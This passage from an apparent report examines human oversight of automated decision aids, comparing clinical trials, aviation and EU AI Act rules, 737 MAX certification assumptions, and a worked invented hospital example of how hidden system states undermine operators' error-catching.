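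Medical trials suggest that physicians working with an AI do not reliably outperform the AI alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use a language model with physicians who had only ordinary references. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 physicians scored 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the AI answered correctly on 168 of the 192 questions that three physicians rated, or 87.5 percent, so it probably did better alone than the physicians did with its help. A 2026 trial cited in *AI Consilium* (2026) found that physicians improved whether they consulted the AI before or after forming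 their own opinion, but they did not automatically outperform the AI alone.

These results would justify removing the human supervisor if all errors were equally serious and the AI in service handled only the kinds of case in the experiments. Suppose an aid is right in 95 of 100 cases, and a nurse corrects two of its five errors but wrongly overrules four of its correct recommendations (invented figures). Accuracy falls to 93 percent, but the supervision was still worth having if the two corrected errors would have killed patients and the nurse's four mistakes led only to extra blood tests. If the four overruled recommendations were the urgent ones, the supervision may have done more harm than good. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases, so a test should also record how much harm each error would have done.

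In the new analysis, the combinations that did best tended to have people and AI handle different parts of the task. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the earlier analysis found that combinations beat both the person and the AI when the person alone did better than the AI alone. These comparisons are between different experiments, so they do not prove that dividing the work caused the gain, but they suggest giving the nurse a part of the job that the aid does badly, such as examining patients who have no fresh results, instead of asking for a second opinion on every alert.

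### Tests that continue as people get used to the aid

Most of these experiments last an hour or two, while a nurse may use the same aid for years. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. Users may come to trust the algorithm too much, tire of its alerts or learn when it is reliable.

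Wang and Baiocchi divide the total effect of such a system into two parts. The immediate effect is the change when a person first uses it, and the habituation effect is the further change after long use. In an invented example, the new screen raises the detection rate on the ward from 40 to 85 percent on the first night, but the rate falls to 60 percent after six months. The immediate effect is +45 percentage points, the habituation effect is −25 and the total is +20. A test in the first week would measure only the immediate effect.

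To measure both, they propose having some operators use the system throughout the trial, some never use it, and the rest start or stop on different dates. The operators who stop also show how well people work without the system after getting used to it.

Trials can also use real decisions, which helps in evaluating officials who may overrule an algorithm. The high acceptance rate among the Spanish police officers, for example, does not show what they would have decided without the tool. Wang and Baiocchi describe a field experiment by Imai and colleagues (2023) that compared decisions made with and without an algorithm. A judge decided whether to release defendants before trial and saw the algorithm's assessment in randomly chosen cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) used the same trial to compare the judge alone, the judge with the algorithm and the algorithm alone. Imai and colleagues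 found no sign that seeing the assessment in one case affected the judge's later decisions, but they acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

The hospital could not ethically make the aid miss a dangerous case on a real ward, so it would still need the simulated ward to test whether nurses notice a missing alert. On a real ward, it could run the new aid in the background for some patients, record the alerts it would have raised, and compare how nurses respond to those patients with how they respond to patients whose alerts they see.

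## Find out what regulators require as proof

A test on the simulated ward would measure how often the hospital's nurses catch a patient who gets worse during a silence, but few regulators would ask for that figure. Most want the applicant, the company seeking approval, to show that the system gives its operator suitable information and controls. Only some want to see operators use them. Rules for aircraft, hospitals, cars and weapons look very different, but we can compare them by what an applicant must show about the human.

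### Airliner cockpits

Section 25.1302 of the US airworthiness rules has covered cockpit equipment since 2013. Its text, in eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, requires applicants to show that trained pilots can safely perform every task that goes with the equipment's intended function. The equipment must give pilots clear information in time to use it, and must let them see what their actions have done if safety depends on knowing. As far as practicable, it must also help them manage the errors that can reasonably be expected in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses nearly identical wording in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*.

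The part most relevant to hidden states requires equipment to behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way wherever this matters to the pilots' tasks, and to let them intervene. FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), the guidance on this rule, explains that pilots need enough information to know what the system will do after they act or the situation changes, but do not need to know all of its internal logic. Heymann and Degani made the same distinction by letting two internal states share one indication if the difference did not affect the task.

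The dismiss button on the invented ward would fail this requirement, because the nurse cannot predict whether it will start a short silence or a long one. But an applicant who did not know about the two silences would not know to report the failure.

The guidance exempts "automatic systems" from the requirement for predictable behaviour. These run by themselves or are only switched on and off by pilots, as engine controls are. MCAS, which the Lion Air pilots did not know existed, could arguably have been one of them. After the accidents, a committee appointed by the US Department of Transportation recommended that applicants systematically assess how crews interact with automated systems that are active during manual flight.

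For other automated systems, the FAA recommends that displays show what the pilots entered, what the system is doing now, what it is trying to achieve, what it will do next and when it moves between states. The current mode should stay in view, and a mode change that nobody commanded should be clear enough for pilots to notice. These are recommendations, so an applicant may propose another way to comply with the rule.

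The FAA accepts five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What the applicant supplies | Do people try the equipment? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of similarity | A comparison with equipment already approved | No |
| Design description | Drawings, a layout or a design philosophy | No |
| Calculation or analysis | For example, a study of what pilots can see from their seats | No |
| Evaluation | A report on trials in a mock-up, simulator or aircraft, usually without an FAA official present | Usually |
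| Test | A trial of equipment that matches the approved design, with an FAA official present | Usually |

An applicant can meet some requirements without testing the equipment with pilots. The FAA expects stronger evidence for designs that are more novel, complex or closely connected to other systems. For a new way of managing displays, the applicant should use a simulator or a flight test, because analysis alone is not enough. The FAA also warns against relying too much on similarity to existing designs, since two features that worked well on separate aircraft may conflict in one cockpit. The guidance does not specify what share of pilots must notice a mode change.

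### Autopilot modes

Autopilots have their own rule, section 25.1329, which the FAA revised in 2006. eCFR's *Flight guidance system* requires the aircraft to show the current mode, any mode armed to take over, and any transition between modes. The position of a selector switch does not count as showing the mode. This would have ruled out the cruise control that Andre and Degani analysed, because the switches were the driver's only indication of the mode.

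The rule also covers how pilots take over from the autopilot. Each pilot must have a quick way to disconnect the autopilot without letting go of the controls, and a light and a sound must warn both pilots when it disconnects. Pushing against the autopilot must not create a hazard. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) describes one acceptable way to comply and also covers interactions with the trim system.

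Pilots can miss many mode changes even when the display shows every one. On Boeing aircraft, a green box appears briefly around a new mode code. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes Boeing research in which pilots failed to detect 30 to 40 percent of these changes. The rule requires an indication that pilots can see and a design that minimises confusion, but it sets no limit on how many changes pilots may miss.

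Elsewhere the rule relies on an assumption about the pilots. The autopilot must not cause a hazardous deviation even when it malfunctions, provided that the pilot begins to correct it "within a reasonable period of time". Someone has to estimate how long is reasonable, and a wrong estimate can contribute to a crash, as it did in the 737 MAX accidents.

### What changed after the 737 MAX

When Boeing assessed the hazards of MCAS, it assumed, based on FAA guidance, that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond in a particular way. In 2019 the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, warned that the pilots in both accidents had not responded as assumed. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said they had faced several alarms at once, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop tools to check such assumptions and then write their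 use into its rules.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* describes as a major change to how the FAA approves airliners. Once the regulations required by the Act are in place, the FAA may not approve a new or amended aircraft type unless the applicant has used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond when something goes wrong (Abbott 2021, *FAA Human Factors and Systems Safety Activities*).

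Applying this requirement depends on knowing what human performance is realistic. In February 2021, the FAA was only starting to review research on how quickly pilots respond to alerts. An international panel of regulators had also asked it to reconsider the three-second figure it used in assessing out-of-trim aircraft.

The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) reviewed a dozen reports and other documents on the accidents. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) found no guidance on how to validate a hazard assessment's assumptions about the crew. GAMA recommended that industry create a method covering workload, recognition, response time and errors, and that applicants check each assumption alone and with other cockpit systems operating. GAMA represents manufacturers, so it has an interest in industry writing the method, but little reason to invent a gap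 in the guidance. GAMA's later paper, *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation*, found that industry also lacked detailed criteria for choosing representative pilots. The FAA still listed its 2013 guidance as active in late 2025, although the international panel had recommended updating it.

Regulators tested ordinary pilots before the 737 MAX returned to service. Their evaluation included airline pilots of varied experience from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union (Federal Register, 2020). They concluded that pilots needed special training on the aircraft, partly in a full flight simulator. The evaluation shows that such tests are feasible, but regulators carried it out only after two crashes.

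Another rule, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), requires suitable alerts whenever the flight controls enter a mode that significantly changes or degrades how the aircraft normally handles. It also limits the risk from latent failures, faults that nobody detects and no display shows when they occur. The safety recommendations it addresses date from 1999, 2002 and 2014, so it is not mainly a response to the 737 MAX.

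A latent failure is a hidden state caused by a fault. The long silence on the invented ward would not count as one because no fault caused it.

### The EU AI Act

Rules for airliners were written for equipment whose behaviour engineers can describe. The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, also covers systems whose behaviour their makers often cannot describe. The European Commission gives this difficulty as one reason for the law (*AI Act*). Its human oversight requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores borrowers or acts as a safety component in a product.

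Article 14 says that people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. To the extent appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this job must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or ignore, override or reverse its output
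- intervene, or stop it safely

The Act makes two parties responsible for providing these abilities. The provider, usually the developer, must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation using the system, to put in place. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. These duties are legally binding, unlike the EDPS guidance.

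The supplier of the hospital aid would have to give the nurse a usable screen and explain the aid's limits, and the hospital would have to train the nurse and allow time for checks. Neither could tell the nurse about a silence they had not discovered. Article 14 does not mention modes or hidden states. Its closest requirement is the duty to enable monitoring for unexpected performance, but nurses can notice unexpected performance only if they know what to expect.

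For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider checks its own compliance. Systems that identify people by their faces or other biological traits need an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless the provider fully applies the relevant official standards. A system inside a regulated product goes through that product's approval process, which for many medical devices already involves a notified body. The hospital aid would therefore probably need an outside assessment, while a system that sorts job applications would not.

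Either way, the provider's technical file must include an assessment of the oversight measures. The Act requires tests of the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, but it does not expressly require similar tests of the people overseeing it. An assessor or a court could still decide that oversight is "effective" only if somebody has shown that it works.

Technical standards could settle this question. If a provider follows a harmonised standard (an official European standard listed under the Act), its system is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

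The delay was one reason the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed these requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment is mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. For human oversight, the more immediate difficulty is that providers cannot yet look up what level of performance would be enough.

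### EASA's proposal for AI in aviation

Aviation has its own approval system, so the EU applies the AI Act's requirements there through aviation law. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a first proposal for doing so, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reports that the public had three months to comment.

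EASA sorts AI systems by how they share work with people. The descriptions below come from a paper EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference of aviation authorities.

| Level | What the AI does | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | No direct interaction |
| 1 | Assists with information, analysis or decisions | Uses the assistance |
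| 2 | Makes decisions or takes actions automatically, as part of a team | Works with the AI and oversees it |
| 3 | Carries out operations | Little or no intervention as they happen |

The first proposal prepares for Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace. The invented hospital aid is hard to place between them. It seems to belong to Level 1 because it advises a nurse, but it also decides by itself when to stop alerting, which is closer to Level 2. An applicant who looked only at the alerts would choose Level 1.

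According to EASA's paper, placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Applicants have to describe a workable role for the person, with training, responsibility, alerts, override and recovery, and authorities should ask whether that role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. EASA's November 2025 conference slides also list over-reliance on the AI among the human factors topics. These are the right subjects for a test with operators, but neither document states what result such a test must produce.

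The paper also suggests that an AI tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, which could save a great deal of work. But if the verifier is tired and accepts most outputs, the exemption removes a check on the tool and puts little in its place. The exemption is therefore justified only as far as there is evidence that the verifier catches errors.

The proposal deals with learned behaviour more directly than older cockpit rules. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it covers unintended behaviour, changes in performance over time and data from outside the conditions the system was designed for. EASA would not allow certified systems to keep learning in service. Developers would train them offline and release updates through a controlled process. This prevents new states from appearing between updates, but it would not have prevented the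 long silence in the ward's aid, which was already present when the aid was installed.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule than EASA's framework, which allows systems to act under human oversight. The association told Halldale that humans should remain the only decision-makers and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work. The pilots have good reason to distrust systems that nobody can inspect, but requiring an explanation for each output would not have exposed the long silence, because the aid produces no output during it.

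EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, to connect this general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. That proposal had probably not appeared by September, because EASA's paper from that month does not mention it. The paper does list a proposed new version of EASA's guidance, *AI Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03*, published on 3 June 2026. Applicants can use these documents to prepare, but they are not settled requirements. Approval of more autonomous systems may be far off. The head of training at a flight school told Halldale that EASA expects no Level 2 approvals before 2035.

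### Medical devices, cars and weapons

Medical device regulators come closer to asking for observed performance. In its 2016 guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tells manufacturers to identify the tasks in which a mistake could cause serious harm. At least 15 representative users from each distinct user group then perform these tasks in realistic conditions. The manufacturer has to investigate any mistakes and decide whether the design caused them.

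Such a test is good at finding common problems, but by the calculation used for the nurses, 15 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18 percent. The result also depends on the scenarios. If the manufacturer of the hospital aid tested nurses only with patients whose results were arriving, every silence would last ten minutes and the test would go well.

Under US law, certain software that advises health professionals is exempt from medical device regulation if, among other conditions, the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so do not have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption does not require evidence that professionals actually carry out this review.

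UN Regulation No. 171, in force since 2024, covers car systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. The car must show the system's status, monitor whether the driver is engaged and warn the driver if not. This monitoring checks the driver throughout each journey, which no approval test can do, but a driver may watch the road and still misunderstand which mode the system is in.

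In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the regulator can act afterwards. Tesla recalled about two million cars there in December 2023 because the controls meant to keep drivers from misusing Autopilot might not have been enough.

Military rules leave more to interpretation. The 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not define which levels are appropriate. It also requires realistic testing, an interface that trained operators can readily understand, and clear feedback on the weapon's status.

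There are no international rules on autonomous weapons yet. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing them, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, and the governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

### The regimes side by side

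| Regime | What the applicant must show about the human | Evidence accepted | Does it address hidden state changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner cockpits (US and Europe) | Trained pilots can do their tasks, predict the equipment and intervene | Similarity, description, analysis, evaluation or test | Yes, for known modes |
| EASA's AI proposal (not yet in force) | The person has a realistic role and can override and recover | Risk assessment, performance data and monitoring in service | Partly: covers unintended behaviour and bars learning in service |
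| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Overseers can understand, monitor, override and stop the system | Technical file; an outside assessment for some systems | Only indirectly, as unexpected performance |
| Medical devices (US) | Users can perform critical tasks without serious mistakes | Tests with representative users | Only if a test scenario triggers the change |
| Driver assistance (UN rules) | The driver stays engaged and can see the system's status | Approval tests, documents and reports from service | Yes, for known modes |
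| Autonomous weapons (US) | Commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement | Realistic testing and senior review | Partly, through feedback on status |

In every row, the strongest provisions concern states that someone has already identified. Each state a company finds needs a display, a procedure or a test, so a company that searches its learned system thoroughly may create more work for itself than one that does not search. An assessor can reduce the incentive not to search by asking for the record of the search, including the inputs that engineers did not vary.

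### Means of oversight and measured performance

Most of these rules arguably require the means of oversight, such as a display, a stop button or a training course, but seldom a measurement of how well people use them. For aircraft, the NTSB and GAMA said that applicants relied on assumptions about pilots without an agreed way to check them. The AI Act has the same gap, since a provider can document a stop button in detail without knowing how often anyone would press it in time.

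In its 2013 guidance, the FAA says that even well-trained and rested crews using good equipment make mistakes, and that no validated method can reliably predict how likely these mistakes are or every sequence of events they may be part of. It therefore assesses human error separately from the numerical assessment of equipment failures, and asks for designs that help crews detect and recover from mistakes. It also considers projects too varied for a single method of proof. EASA similarly wants the effort to match the risk and the degree of reliance on the AI.

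These are strong reasons against demanding a precise error rate. An applicant would need 299 independent trials without a miss to support a claim that operators miss fewer than one fault in 100. Operators are also probably more alert in a test than they will be in service, and a pass mark could encourage applicants to choose easy scenarios.

They are weaker reasons for not measuring at all, because a test too small to prove that a design is good can still expose a bad one. If pilots miss 30 percent of mode changes, the lower figure from Boeing's research, and ten pilots each face one change, the chance that all ten notice is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent, so the test would very probably reveal the problem. A regulator could require such a test without claiming to know the exact error rate in service, and could have the applicant publish the scenarios, the number of operators and every miss.

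Regulators can also require proof of safety that doesn't depend on a probability. In its 2024 rule, the FAA says that calculating one is impractical for flight control jams. Applicants must show that the aircraft can still fly and land safely after the jams covered by the rule's specific requirement, and may not argue that those jams are too unlikely to matter. A regulator could treat a missed change of state in the same way. The supplier of the hospital aid would have to assume that the nurse does not notice a silence, and then show that the patient is still safe when it ends. A six-hour silence would be very hard to defend, but a 30-minute limit might be accepted, depending on how quickly patients on that ward can deteriorate.

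## Decide how much safety to attribute to the operator

If a hospital expects its nurses to catch 95 of every 100 errors that its decision aid makes, it is claiming that they cut the risk to a twentieth. This claimed reduction is the nurses' safety credit. The hospital has a reason to set the credit high, because doing so can make an aid that is too dangerous to run alone look acceptable on paper, and it costs almost nothing when the nurses are already on the ward.

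### Errors and misses that coincide

In this invented example, a case is one patient during one shift, and the aid makes an error when a patient gets worse without an alert. In 98 percent of cases, the aid makes 0.5 errors per 1,000 cases, and nurses catch 95 percent of them. In the other 2 percent, a dismissed alert has caused the aid to stay silent for a long time. The aid then makes 25 errors per 1,000 cases, and nurses catch only 30 percent of them because they take the lack of alerts as a good sign.

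The hospital does not know about the long silence. Its records show that the aid makes 0.99 errors per 1,000 cases overall. It tested nurses only on ordinary cases, where they missed 5 percent of the aid's errors. Multiplying the two rates (0.00099 × 0.05) gives about one uncaught error in 20,000 cases. The table shows what would actually happen in two million cases.

| State of the aid | Cases | Errors | Caught | Uncaught |
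|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,960,000 | 980 | 931 | 49 |
| Long silence | 40,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| Total | 2,000,000 | 1,980 | 1,231 | 749 |

The true rate is one uncaught error in about 2,700 cases, more than seven times the predicted rate. The 2 percent of cases in the long silence account for half of the errors and 93 percent of the uncaught ones.

Multiplying the aid's error rate by the nurses' miss rate would have worked with the right miss rate. Nurses miss 749 of the 1,980 errors, or 38 percent, and 0.00099 × 0.378 gives the true figure. Testing nurses on a representative sample of all cases would have given a miss rate of 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 70, or 6.3 percent, which predicts one uncaught error in 16,000 cases. The sample has to represent the aid's errors, which cluster in a few cases.

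In general, if e is the aid's error rate in a given state and m is the operator's miss rate in that state, the average rate of uncaught errors is

E[em] = E[e] E[m] + Cov(e, m)

The covariance is positive when the aid errs most in the same states in which people most often miss its errors. Here it makes up 83 percent of the total. More training for ordinary work would barely help, since 700 uncaught errors would remain even if nurses caught every error in ordinary work.

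The hospital could discover the gap without knowing its cause by looking back at patients who got worse without an alert and counting how many the nurses had noticed in time. It would find about 62 percent instead of 95. But at this error rate, it takes about 100,000 cases to collect 100 errors, and some of those patients would already have come to harm.

### The pilot response that Boeing assumed

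Boeing made a similar mistake with MCAS, the software that pushed the 737 MAX's nose down after a false sensor reading. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions in the hazard analysis: pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and counter it with the normal controls; they would need no exceptional skill or strength to do so; they would act immediately to relieve the force on the control column; and they would follow the procedure they had memorised. Boeing therefore rated an unwanted activation as "major", less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determined how strict the system's safety requirements would be.

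Boeing had pilots try the failure in a simulator, but it simulated only the stabiliser's movement, not the faulty sensor that could cause it. In both accidents, the sensor that triggered MCAS also set off several other warnings, so the pilots had the most to work out just when MCAS was pushing the nose down. The same fault therefore raised both the system's error rate and the pilots' miss rate, as the long silence does on the ward.

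The NTSB found that none of the three crews who encountered this fault responded as Boeing had assumed. One crew, on the Lion Air flight just before the accident, landed safely. They noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself and cut the power to the trim motor. When they restored the power, the problem came back, so they cut it again and trimmed by hand. Three flights are too few to give a success rate, but they show that a crew could save the aircraft without knowing that MCAS existed, and that Boeing could not count on crews to do so.

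Boeing also assumed that pilots could react within four seconds, which was one reason for the "major" rating, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. The House Transportation Committee (2020) found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had described the condition as "catastrophic". CBS News reports that this result dated from 2012 and appeared in six internal reports, but that Boeing never told the FAA or its customers. Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong.

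*Human Factors Information and Processes* (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024), a review for the FAA, cites simulator studies from the early 1980s in which pilots took eight to eleven seconds to begin responding to alerts that needed immediate action. They took two to three seconds to notice the alert, five to six to decide what to do and one to two to begin doing it.

Response times in other situations are very different. Pilots obeyed a collision-avoidance command in under two seconds when an earlier warning had prepared them for it. In another study, the automation levelled off an aircraft that the pilots had set to descend. Only 7 of 16 pilots understood why and responded correctly, and they took 18 seconds on average. Cardosi and colleagues add that simulator results are a best case and that times from one group of pilots do not apply directly to all pilots. An applicant who puts a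 response time in a safety case should therefore state the situation in which it was measured and how many people never responded.

### Credit earned in another organisation

A hospital that cannot afford its own tests might use a catch rate measured at another hospital with the same aid. Kahn and colleagues illustrate the risk by comparing two American air-defence systems with similar automation, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both can identify aircraft and missiles, and in their most automatic mode they fire unless a person stops them.

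The Army made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and reviewers criticised the operators' training for relying on rote drills. Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003, including two in which it misclassified coalition aircraft and three people died. In some of the incidents, the system was only semi-automatic, and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target.

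The Navy gave people a larger role. Several qualified sailors work on identifying each contact, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the identification equipment might be malfunctioning. But in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with AEGIS, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The crew had reported a descending military aircraft, although AEGIS had correctly identified it as civilian and climbing.

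Patriot operators let the machine's error through, whereas the *Vincennes* crew replaced a correct reading with their own error. A catch rate reflects only how well operators catch the machine's errors, so a safety case also has to subtract the errors that operators introduce.

This comparison cannot show which approach is safer, because the incidents happened 15 years apart in different conflicts, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian ships at the time, and the comparison doesn't include how many errors either service caught. It does suggest that a catch rate depends on staffing, training and orders as well as on the machine, so a hospital should not use a catch rate measured on a ward that works differently.

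### Full credit, measured credit or none

Applied to the invented ward, the main positions give very different results.

| Position | Share of errors credited to nurses | Predicted uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit for a trained nurse | 95% in every state | 1 in 20,200 cases |
| Credit as measured in each state | 95%, but 30% in a long silence | 1 in 2,700 cases |
| No credit for a state the nurse cannot see | 95%, but 0% in a long silence | 1 in 1,900 cases |

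The case for giving the operator full credit is partly practical, because human performance is hard to measure and a standard assumption treats all applicants alike. Boeing told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. But an untested assumption can stay wrong for decades. In 2002, a joint FAA and industry study concluded that methods for validating assumed human responses needed to improve.

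Credit as measured avoids this problem only if the tests cover the right states. To support a credit of 95 percent with 95 percent confidence, the hospital would also need 59 independent trials in that state with no misses.

An operator may notice harm without seeing the hidden state that causes it. A nurse who takes a patient's blood pressure can find that the patient is getting worse whatever the aid is doing, and the Lion Air crew who landed safely did something similar. Giving operators no credit in unseen states, on the grounds that people cannot respond to something they have no sign of, is therefore usually too low an estimate. Zero is still a reasonable figure to use until someone has measured the true one, but a hospital must not treat it as a reason to cut staff, because nurses catch errors that the calculation leaves out.

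### Oversight as cover, operators as scapegoats

A more serious objection is that crediting the operator at all helps bad systems get adopted. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies and concludes that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Green argues that the policies do harm because requiring human review makes officials and the public feel safe with algorithms they would not otherwise accept. Some laws also restrict only "solely" automated decisions, so an agency can avoid the restrictions by adding a person who approves everything.

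Green's clearest example is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness but allowed judges to consult it as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the tool. Green points out that a tool that never changes a decision is useless. If it does change decisions, the judges' discretion has to work as a safeguard, and the evidence he reviews suggests that judges often override such tools in ways that make outcomes worse.

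Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, early headlines blamed human error. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full, and shut off pumps that the reactor needed.

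Certification can produce the same result. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the handover then fails, the failure can only be attributed to the pilot. Similarly, if the hospital's safety case assumes that nurses catch 95 percent of errors in every state, every patient they miss during a long silence will look like a nurse's lapse.

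Both arguments have limits that their authors acknowledge. Green cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he calls it an open question how much oversight could improve with better design and training. The later trial in which physicians saw traffic-light ratings suggests that some improvement is possible. Green replies that even effective oversight could not justify an unjust system and would make it harder to oppose. That reply is persuasive for police facial recognition, whose purpose some people oppose, but less so for a hospital aid, whose purpose almost everyone supports.

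Elish offers a counterexample: in the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer when the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose. Elish studies public perceptions, mainly in the United States, rather than how courts assign liability.

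Neither of them wants to leave the machine unsupervised. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before it uses an algorithm. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* takes a middle position, in which operators are the last safeguard but not the only one, and designers and commanders must compensate earlier for the operators' limits. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, suggest asking what effect any "human in the loop" has and what evidence there is for it. These positions all allow crediting an operator with a measured contribution to safety, but not crediting one merely for being present.

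### What can replace the operator's credit

If the measured credit is too low, the hospital can reduce how much depends on the nurse.

| Alternative | On the invented ward | What it depends on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower permitted use | Use the aid only for patients with fresh results | Knowing where the hidden state begins | Nurses look after the other patients without the aid |
| Independent monitor | An alarm sounds when vital signs leave the patient's limits | Data and equipment that the aid does not share | More false alarms |
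| Interpretable model | Engineers read the rule for silences before installation | A model short enough to read | New development, and perhaps lower accuracy |
| Safe default | The aid resumes watching after 30 minutes | A default that still works when other parts fail | More repeated alerts |
| Refusal | Nurses work without the aid | Adequate routine checks | The loss of every early warning |

Narrowing the use is the most effective option in the example. Without the long silence, the rate falls to 49 uncaught errors in 1,960,000 cases, or one in 40,000. But the hospital can only exclude a state that it has found.

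An independent monitor does not require that knowledge. If a simple alarm caught 90 percent of the aid's errors in both states (an invented figure), 198 errors would remain in two million cases, or about one in 10,100, even if the nurse caught none of them. This holds only if the alarm works as well during a long silence as at other times. If it reads the same late entries in the patient's record as the aid, the two will fail together, and the hospital will repeat with the alarm the mistake it made with the nurse.

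The opposite happened with a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which did not operate while Uber's software was driving. Elish cites reporting that the Volvo system would probably have stopped the car in time. Without it, the only safeguard was a safety driver, who was looking down. She faced possible criminal charges.

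An interpretable model mainly helps the engineers. If the aid were a short list of rules, they could find the six-hour silence by reading it. The nurse might not benefit. Green cites an experiment in which making a model transparent reduced people's ability to detect and correct its errors.

Boeing had already built a version of MCAS that relied less on pilots. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the version on the Air Force's KC-46 tanker moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had limited power to push the nose down. It used at least two sensors, and pilots could deactivate it by pulling back on the stick, which they would probably have done even without knowing what was wrong. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which is highly critical of Boeing, but this design comparison does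 not depend on their view of the company.

Automatic protection can also disappear when people need it most. Airbus aircraft normally prevent pilots from stalling them. When ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft switched to a mode without this protection. One pilot pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. A safe default therefore has to work even when the system's inputs are wrong. Otherwise, operators will have to handle the hardest cases themselves, with little practice at them.

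Developers can refuse a particular way of sharing work between people and machines. Google concluded that it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a driver in difficult situations, so it stopped pursuing cars that would do this but kept developing self-driving cars. Green would ban some uses of algorithms outright. For the rest, he would weigh how far the algorithm can be trusted against how much individual judgement the decision needs. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of judgement, he would have people decide alone.

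### A decision rule and its costs

For each state s, let p be its share of cases, e the aid's error rate and m the nurses' miss rate. The predicted rate of uncaught errors is then

R = Σ pₛ eₛ mₛ

The hospital can use this sum to decide as follows:

1. Set the highest acceptable R before testing anyone.
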